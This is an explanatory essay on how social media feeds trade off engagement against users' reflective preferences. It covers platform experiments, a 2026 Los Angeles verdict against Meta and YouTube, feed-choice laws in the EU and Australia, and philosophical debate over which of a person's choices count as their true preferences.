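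These results suggest that people eventually use a platform less if it shows them too much clickbait, even though they click on it in the meantime. Short experiments could miss this effect. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. After a test that short, Facebook might have dropped its clickbait filter and YouTube might have kept its tabloids.

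Quality scores still do not measure reflective preferences, because they ignore differences between users. Surveys and other direct feedback can capture some of these differences. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. In 2022 it used signals such as clicks on the X that hides a post to predict what people would dislike. Survey measures of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3 per cent, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

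Ranking changes have little effect on broader measures, typically shifting well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Even satisfaction with the platform rarely changes enough for an experiment to detect. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works", because a platform can reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers but can't easily make them happier. A platform that waited for better well-being scores before changing its feed would probably never change it.

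### Meaningful social interactions

Facebook's best-known attempt to look beyond time spent began in January 2018, when chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour what friends and family share over posts from publishers and brands (Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg Promises to Make Your Facebook Feed ‘More Meaningful’*, 2018). According to Columbia Journalism Review, he cited research suggesting that content from publishers and brands did less for people's well-being. The head of News Feed, Mosseri (2018), summed up the goal in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* as more connecting with people and less "consuming media in isolation".

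Zuckerberg predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook after the changes to its feed, and by the end of the month Fortune (2018) reported a fall of about 5 per cent. He argued that the remaining time would be more valuable, including to advertisers, because people who care about something are willing to see ads to experience it.

Facebook could not observe whether an exchange was meaningful, so its ranking used a proxy. The company said it would predict which posts people would want to discuss, share and react to (quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Facebook Will Show Less Content From Publishers & Brands In News Feed*, 2018). Nieman Lab (2021) reports that emoji reactions, including the angry face, at one point counted five times as much as a like. At that rate, a 3 per cent chance of an angry reaction adds more to a post's score than a 10 per cent chance of a like.

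In internal documents obtained by The Wall Street Journal (2021), staff warned that the change was making Facebook an angrier place. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts drew comments and reactions and so ranked higher. A team of data scientists wrote of "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news. In another memo, quoted in News Media Alliance's *The Facebook Files Reveal Direct Knowledge of Harmful Policies and Practices*, staff wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. The alliance lobbies for publishers, whose posts the change had pushed down, but it was quoting Facebook's own employees.

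Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that the ranking changes were not to blame for the world's divisions. He may well be right, but the claim in the memos was only that the ranking rewarded angry posts and that publishers had noticed.

The company's own experiments had mildly favourable or neutral results. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in a 2018 comparison, 0.5 per cent more people chose the highest level of satisfaction among users who got the change than among those who did not. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. However, such experiments could not detect the problem the memos describe. Once publishers write angrier posts, both groups see them, so the part of the harm that affects both equally does not show up in the comparison.

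Comments probably became a worse sign of a worthwhile conversation once people started writing posts to collect them. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to rank political posts higher. The change addressed that incentive for political posts, but it didn't establish which exchanges people find meaningful.

### When it pays to serve reflective preferences

A platform gains from serving reflective preferences if its users would otherwise leave. When YouTube added watch time to its ranking in 2012, views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but the company reported better retention in the long run. Some engagement also earns little revenue. YouTube says many advertisers refuse to appear next to borderline content, such as conspiracy theories that nearly break its rules, so each view of such a video loses a chance to show an ad.

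The gains can take a long time to arrive. Suppose a platform loses 3 per cent of its users every month, and a new feed reduces the time each user spends by 10 per cent but cuts the monthly loss to 2 per cent. If advertising revenue is proportional to time spent and nobody new joins, monthly revenue starts 10 per cent lower, overtakes the old feed's after about ten months, and makes up the accumulated shortfall after about two years. A manager who has to show results this quarter would therefore reject the new feed.

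Giving people what they want on reflection doesn't improve retention among those who would have stayed anyway. Someone who opens an app ten times a day out of habit already counts as a retained user. If she would rather open it twice, giving her what she wants could eliminate most of the advertising the platform shows her. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of the use of popular apps, which suggests that a lot of revenue may depend on unwanted use.

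Platforms have a good commercial reason to remove clickbait, because it annoys people into leaving, but a much weaker one to help people spend less time on content they enjoy. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said users claim to prefer feeds without algorithms but engage less when they get them.

### The Los Angeles verdict

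Courts could change these incentives by making compulsive use expensive for the companies. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her, awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

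A US law known as Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore attacked the design of the products, especially autoplay and endless feeds. Legal Reader's *Judge Refuses New Trial for Meta, Google Case* also lists recommendations and notifications. Throughout the trial, Judge Carolyn Kuhl instructed jurors not to base their decision on the content. In June she refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, writing that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's design caused harm independently of what Kaley saw there.

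In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the case was about moreishness rather than value. Autoplay fits that distinction well, but a recommender system fits it less well because it makes a feed moreish by choosing content. If the verdict stands, it may therefore give companies a clearer reason to change autoplay than to change what their ranking systems predict.

The verdict is a legal finding about one person and doesn't show how many users would scroll less on reflection. Meta maintains that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" and that the lawsuit is an attempt to get around Section 230 and the constitutional protection of free speech. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July 2026, and Google said it would appeal too. The appeals matter beyond this award because more than 3,300 similar cases were pending in California's courts and another 2,400 in federal court. A day before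 the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta for harm to children's mental health and safety, which Meta also said it would appeal.

Lawsuits can also make companies' internal research public. Cunningham and colleagues quote Meta documents from a case brought by Massachusetts in 2023. When users had to turn on a setting to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72 per cent did so, but when Meta hid the numbers by default, 35 per cent left them hidden. Taken at face value, the first result would imply that over 99 per cent of users wanted to see the numbers, and the second that 65 per cent did. According to other documents from the case, young users found it overwhelming to change their notification settings.

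### Laws that let people switch the algorithm off

The same problem affects laws that give people a choice of feed. Since 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that does not use a profile of the user. Analysts cited in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* said platforms found ways round this rule, such as making the option difficult to find.

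The European Commission has also used the Act against addictive design. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta in May 2024, in both cases partly over features that may encourage compulsive use. In February 2026, it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations breached the Act. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

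Australia's government announced a draft law on 8 September 2026 that would require platforms to send new and existing users a notification asking which feed they want by default. One option would include posts recommended by an algorithm, and the other would show only posts from friends and creators they follow. The choice would be available to people over 16, and companies could face penalties of up to 109.2 million Australian dollars, according to NPR's *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (2026).

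Australia's draft law still had to go through a consultation, and the US government has objected to fines on American companies, according to PetaPixel's *Australia Plans New Law to Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms* (2026). Communications minister Anika Wells told reporters that the plan goes further than the European rule because users could reject algorithmic recommendations, whereas the EU only requires platforms to offer another feed.

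Accounts of the plan differ on whether users would opt in to recommendations, as NPR writes, or opt out through a pop-up, as The Straits Times describes. The difference matters most for people who ignore the notification. The law may change little if they keep the algorithmic feed, but if they get the feed of followed accounts, it could change what millions of people see, whether or not they would have chosen it. Most of the experts The Straits Times consulted preferred requiring people to ask for the algorithm, but expected this to provoke a fierce backlash from the companies.

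Perhaps few people would switch away from algorithmic feeds. According to The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds*, one in five of more than 6,000 people surveyed in six countries in 2025 said they would turn off personalised recommendations if they could. On Twitter in 2022, between 1 and 10 per cent of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed. Wells expects that many Australians will choose the algorithm and says the government respects that.

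The main benefit of such a notification for reflective preferences is that people would be choosing for future sessions, which should weaken present bias. But Wells said that people could change their minds "over and over", so someone who turns recommendations off on Sunday could turn them back on during a dull bus ride on Monday. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were harder to abandon because changes took effect only the next day. A similar delay would make the choice of feed more useful to people with little self-control, though it would irritate those who had changed their minds.

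The feed of followed accounts does not measure reflective preferences either, and it can still scroll endlessly. The Australian draft would require services to protect children from addictive features, but it would mainly give adults the choice of feed.

A user may also keep the algorithmic feed without being happy with it. Suppose that, on reflection, she would give the algorithmic feed 6 out of 10, the feed of followed accounts 4, and a feed ranked by her considered wishes 9. She keeps the algorithmic feed because it is better than the feed of followed accounts and the law doesn't require the platform to offer the third. As long as she judges accurately, she will switch if the algorithmic feed falls below 4, but the platform has no reason to raise it above 6. If the law also required platforms to admit feeds built by other companies, and one of them scored 8, the platform would have to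 match that score to keep her.

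## Arguments over whether reflective preferences should decide

Someone who turns recommendations off on Sunday and back on during Monday's bus ride has made two conflicting choices. Most proposals for better feeds give more weight to Sunday's choice. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that System 2's preferences are the person's own, and Anwar and colleagues define enrichment as what users genuinely want to optimise. If that assumption is wrong, a feed that corrects for impulse may only replace one arbitrary choice with another.

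### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire to keep scrolling, from second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Suppose Ana and Ben both scroll for an hour in bed every night. Ana is content to do this, while Ben wishes he did not want to. Their phones record the same behaviour, but only Ben is acting against a second-order desire. Frankfurt's own example was an unwilling addict, whom he called a "passive bystander to the forces that move him".

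Brown bases an account of authenticity, or being oneself, partly on this distinction. In his view, the desires Ben endorses make up who he really is, even if he never manages to act on them. Ben is therefore not being himself when he follows a bad habit, however long he has had it.

But a second-order desire is still a desire, and Ben could ask whether he wants to have it. Frankfurt answered that a person settles this by deciding to identify with a desire, and that the decision helps make him who he is. This is plausible for a smoker who has resolved to quit, but many people have never made such a decision about prank videos, so a platform may have no second-order desire to discover.

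Brown argues that feeds built on behavioural signals put what people do in conflict with what they endorse. If he stops at a video for twelve seconds, it could mean that he enjoys such videos, that he is watching because he hates this one, or that his spouse is talking to him. Because clicks and viewing time reveal so little about second-order desires, he concludes that feeds "foster volitional misalignment by design".

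To show that feeds work against what people endorse, Brown needs evidence of a systematic bias, because noise alone would give Ben too many lectures as often as too many pranks. For time spent, he can cite Allcott and colleagues' experiment, in which most participants kept limits that restricted their use. The evidence on content is more mixed. Milli and colleagues' audit found that Twitter's engagement ranking served users worse than a chronological feed for political tweets, but not overall.

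Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein focuses on how platforms influence people. In the Harvard Gazette, he defines manipulation as influence that "fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". Manipulators exploit people's lack of information or their biases, such as a focus on the short term. Sunstein wants people to have a right not to be manipulated, but he also likes recommendation algorithms and would be grateful if one told him about a new book on constitutional law.

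On this definition, a platform could manipulate someone into watching a video she would have approved of anyway, for example by falsely claiming it was about to disappear. It could also respect her choice while offering an honestly labelled prank video that she later regrets watching. The hard case is a ranking that learns from clicks to exploit people's short-term focus, although nobody designed it to. Its effect on users may be the same as that of deliberate manipulation, but it is harder to say where useful personalisation ends and manipulation begins.

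### The rational self that may not exist

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, question whether people have consistent preferences underneath their errors. "Preference purification" is their term for treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and working out what the person would have chosen without them. They argue that this method assumes an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that behavioural economists describe the shell in detail but take the agent's rationality for granted.

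One of their examples is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks for the same delivery time more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungry, than if they chose just after lunch. Everyone chose a week ahead, so a weakness for immediate rewards does not explain the difference. A platform that asked people what they would like to watch next week might also get different answers on a relaxed Sunday and after a hard day at work, and the experiment gives no reason to call either answer the true preference.

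System 2 can't simply take the place of the inner agent either. Infante and colleagues point out that, in dual-system theories, automatic processes evolved before conscious reasoning. Reasoning may therefore be used mainly when automatic processes run into difficulty, which would not require a complete set of preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid claims about the brain, but their model still assigns each item a definite average value to System 2. If people have no settled view of what a clip is worth compared with a documentary, a platform can't estimate that value by collecting better data.

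Infante and colleagues add a thought experiment. Joe, an ordinary man in a cafeteria, takes cream cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same feelings as Joe, but also has perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If his reasons do not determine which matters more, he can take the more prominent one, as Joe does, without making an error in reasoning.

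The same could happen in a feed. Suppose a platform is deciding whether to put a clip or a documentary first, and asks which the user would choose with full information and perfect self-control. If the user would still choose whichever came first, the platform can't use that preference to decide the order.

The critique is strongest when a person values both options and has no settled view of how to weigh them. It is weaker in some other cases. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more for the same electricity because the tariffs are confusing has made a mistake, and a user who clicks on a video for a repair trick it never shows has made a similar one. Infante and colleagues also allow that a two-system model may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit. Someone who sets a time limit every morning and overrides it every night seems comparable.

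Considered preferences can also be defended without assuming an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases its defence of purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. If purifying preferences only means making them fit together, it doesn't require a flawless reasoner inside the user. But the same preferences may be made consistent in several ways. Someone who picks clips at night and documentaries on Sundays could become consistent by giving up either habit.

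Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, denies that getting what one prefers is itself well-being, but thinks that informed, undistorted preferences are usually good evidence of what benefits a person. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise him, but in their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’*, they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack. If Hausman is right, reflective preferences deserve less weight wherever following them does people no good. This may be true of Allcott and colleagues' participants, who came closer to their ideal use without becoming detectably happier.

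Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, which they call regularisation. An economist modelling unemployment by area may have to assign a person with two homes to one of them because the model allows only one address per person. The economist does not claim to have discovered where the person really lives. Similarly, a platform could count survey answers twice as heavily as clicks because it needs some rule, without claiming to know what people truly want. The feed might look the same, but users would know that the platform had made a decision they could dispute.

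### Aspirations and amusements

People also state aspirations they do not hold. Some want to impress whoever is asking, a bias that platforms already face in their surveys. Others are sincere but have adopted the aspiration from people around them. A man whose colleagues all love opera may ask his feed for arias and skip every one for a year. He might be skipping them out of weakness of will or because he never wanted opera.

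Brown's account allows for the second reading. He argues that people need to understand themselves as well as follow their second-order desires, and that it would be strange to remake oneself to suit pursuits one naturally avoids. So a platform should treat a request as open to revision. It could ask the man after a few months whether he still wants the arias, and accept that he may say no.

Reflection can favour light content as well as serious content. Frankfurt's distinction allows for this, since people can endorse their desire to laugh. Sunstein says he doesn't want to see anything about advanced physics, Beethoven or Bach. Infante and colleagues mention a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be acting in the child's interest, but the child isn't mistaken in wanting chocolate, because eating it is pleasurable.

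A platform that scored content by how good for people it looked would impose its own taste on them. Milkman and colleagues' "should" ratings would have a similar limitation if used for recommendations, because they came from volunteers and can't show whether a particular customer, on reflection, wanted a war documentary or an action film on a Friday night.

### Ranking only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to judge what is better for people without deciding which self is the real one. They look at choices in many settings, which may differ in timing, in the order of the options or in which option is the default. The analyst first decides which settings to accept as evidence. Then

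x ranks above y if the person never chooses y, in any accepted setting, when x is available

If people choose x in some settings and y in others, the two may remain unranked.

Take the viewer from the earlier example, for whom a clip is worth 7 at once and a documentary 10 a day later. She gives future rewards a weight of 0.6. Now add a personality quiz worth 3 at once. The table shows how much each option is worth to her when she chooses:

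| When she chooses | Clip | Documentary | Quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the spot | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| A day ahead | 4.2 | 6 | 1.8 |

The user never picks the quiz when the clip or the documentary is available, so both rank above it. She picks the clip over the documentary on the spot but the documentary over the clip a day ahead, so neither ranks above the other. The documentary would rank higher only if its later value were above 11.7, because she would then choose it in both settings, and the clip would rank higher if that value were below 7. Between those values, the platform can tell that it should drop the quiz but not whether to put the clip or the documentary first.

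Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings contain no cycles. Under the criterion, whatever a person picks from a list in an accepted setting can't rank below anything else on that list, and no other criterion with this property ranks more pairs. But if on-the-spot choices count, a platform can never conclude that watching a clip was a mistake.

The criterion is especially cautious about distant benefits. Suppose a viewer gives future rewards a weight of 0.95, with one day as the unit of time and no other discounting. In a single choice, she would give up a clip today for a language lesson that pays off in 30 days if the lesson were worth just over 1.05 times as much. But there are sequences of choices in which she faces a slightly smaller, earlier reward every day. She foresees that she will give in tomorrow, so she gives in today. By Bernheim and Rangel's formula, the lesson therefore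 ranks above the clip only if it is worth more than

1/0.95³⁰ ≈ 4.7 times as much

They acknowledge that with such short periods the criterion may only be useful for decisions with short horizons.

An analyst who counts choices from fewer settings can rank more options. The documentary ranks above the clip if only advance choices count, and below it if only on-the-spot choices count. Bernheim and Rangel describe an argument for each. Choosing in advance may protect people from lapses of self-control, or it may lead them to over-intellectualise a pleasure they can appreciate only in the moment. The analyst can't tell from the choices alone which argument is right. Infante and colleagues object that discarding choices because the person's reasoning was impaired is in effect another form of purification.

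### Choosing which self to serve

Anwar and colleagues compare their recommender to libertarian paternalism, Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler's idea that institutions should steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose otherwise. But they deny that the designer's decision is paternalistic. They argue that their system imposes no moral standard of its own, and that every recommender has to serve either what users value or what tempts them, so the designer only chooses "which 'self' to serve".

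Designers can't avoid influencing people. Sunstein and Thaler give the example of a cafeteria, where something has to be at the front of the counter. Even a chronological feed favours posts by people who post often.

However, someone must still decide which moments count as reflection. Anwar and colleagues assume that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, which is reasonable but is still a guess by the designer. A viewer may give a dull film about a famine five stars because a lower rating would feel disrespectful, and the system would treat the film as enriching.

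They also suggest letting users choose at the start between their recommender and one based on engagement. Users would always choose theirs, they say, because it serves the goals of the self that is choosing. This assumes that the reflective self is the one answering. Suppose the reflective feed has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and the engagement feed has 3 and 8. Anwar and colleagues' simulations typically give enrichment a weight of about 0.75 in ratings and 0.25 in choices. With those weights, their own formula gives:

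| Weight on enrichment | Reflective feed | Engagement feed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6.5 | 4.25 | Reflective |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 6.75 | Engagement |

The same user might choose the reflective feed when asked in a calm moment at registration, but the engagement feed when asked by a pop-up mid-session. So whoever decides when to ask has some control over the answer.

A platform can also be paternalistic in how it steers users, even when it steers them toward their own goals. Hausman and Welch (2010), whom Infante and colleagues discuss, argue that taking advantage of people's psychological foibles reduces their control over their choices, even if it benefits them. A platform that puts a documentary first because people click on whatever comes first is using position bias, just as an engagement-based feed does. The objection is much weaker if the user has asked for the documentary and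 knows why it is there.

Users could also decide which moments count. Ben might set his feed to follow what he chooses on Sunday mornings and ignore what he taps after midnight. Ana might say she knows she picks clips at night and wants the platform to give her what she picks. Infante and colleagues cite work by Sugden suggesting that people who know their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices. On reflection, Ana could want an engagement-based feed. The timing of the platform's request for such an instruction still matters, but the platform no longer has to guess whether she sees her late-night choices as mistakes.

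### Preferences that the feed has shaped

A feed may change what people want on reflection as well as what they click. A 16-year-old told Emily Weinstein, an education researcher writing in the Harvard Gazette, that her feed was full of posts about marrying at 18 and having children by 20, which made that seem like how "it's supposed to be". If she came to want that life, it would be hard to tell how much of the wish came from the feed. But a 17-year-old whose feed was full of prom posts said they didn't really change how she felt about prom.

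In an experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching off X's algorithm did not detectably reverse its political influence. This suggests that some effects of a ranking can persist after the ranking is switched off, although political positions aren't the same as preferences about a feed.

A platform that judges its feed by what users say later can improve its results by changing their tastes. Suppose a user would now give a feed of outrage 3 out of 10 and a feed of local news 7. A year of local news would leave her tastes unchanged, but after a year of outrage she would give outrage 9 and local news 2. A platform that tried to maximise her rating at the end of the year would choose outrage, for a rating of 9 rather than 7, even though she preferred local news at the start.

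Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) study this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They propose that designers use records of past behaviour to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change people's preferences. Designers would then penalise the recommender when the predicted changes depart from "safe shifts", such as those that would happen without the system's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still produced engagement.

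Real users are harder to model, and nobody can observe how a particular person would have changed without the feed. Someone also has to specify a safe baseline. Friends, teachers and newspapers change people's preferences too, and few would want to undo all of that influence.

Some changes that begin with a feed are welcome. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. Brown thinks the recommendations helped House understand herself by raising a question that she then answered. Strictly penalising the system for every change it caused, or showing her only what she had asked for, might have prevented this.

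He contrasts her with Farah, a fictional progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative, and sees less of her family to try to stop. The system actually recommended the posts because of where she lives. An explanation of the recommendations would have corrected her mistake.

The contrast suggests asking whether people would still endorse a change if they knew how the feed had caused it. Farah probably would not. House might, because her conclusion rested on her own feelings and not just on what Netflix had inferred. But someone whose feed has shown her outrage for two years might learn exactly how the ranking worked and still prefer it, because her standards have changed along with her tastes. Endorsement after long exposure can therefore mean that the feed helped a person discover something, or only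 that she has adapted to the feed.

### When the tests disagree

A platform could test whether a preference is reflective by asking for endorsement in advance, by asking again afterwards, or by trying to predict what the person would endorse with full information. Suppose a user gives these answers about four items:

| Item | In advance | The next morning | With full information |
|---|---|---|---|
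| Recipe video | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Silly clips after a late shift | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lecture on pensions | Yes | No | Yes |
| True-crime series | No | Yes | No |

A user decided in advance not to watch some clips because she underestimated how tired she would be, but the next morning she was glad she had watched them. A lecture bored her, but she did not know it could save her $2,000 in fees. She enjoyed a true-crime series without knowing that its makers had invented evidence against a real person.

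If the platform requires all three tests to agree, in the spirit of Bernheim and Rangel, only the recipe video passes. A majority vote would add the clips and the lecture, but there is no good reason to give the tests equal weight. Advance answers can depend on the person's mood, as the snack experiment shows. Later answers can be distorted in the same ways as regret, and by any change the feed has made to the person's tastes. The full-information test avoids ignorance, but a platform can only guess at the result, and SuperReasoner shows that there may be no definite result.

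More reflection doesn't always lead to a single answer. Infante and colleagues give the example of two choices considered by the statistician Leonard Savage. He preferred a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000.

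These preferences conflict under Savage's own theory. In both cases he could trade an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 for a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, and the outcome in the remaining 89 per cent of cases was the same whatever he chose. Considering that trade on its own, he found that he would rather keep the $500,000, so he reversed his second preference. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict. Similarly, a user may decide that she wants fewer clips if she thinks about her feed after a wasted evening, but more if she thinks about it after an exhausting week.

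Still, a platform can learn what to change when the tests disagree. It could tell the user about the $2,000 before she decides on the lecture and about the invented evidence before she starts the series, then ask her again. The clips are a harder case, because she knew everything important about them except how she would feel after work. The platform could tell her on Sunday that she is usually glad to have watched them after a late shift. If she still says no, the platform has to decide whether to follow Sunday's answer or the one she is likely to give the morning after.
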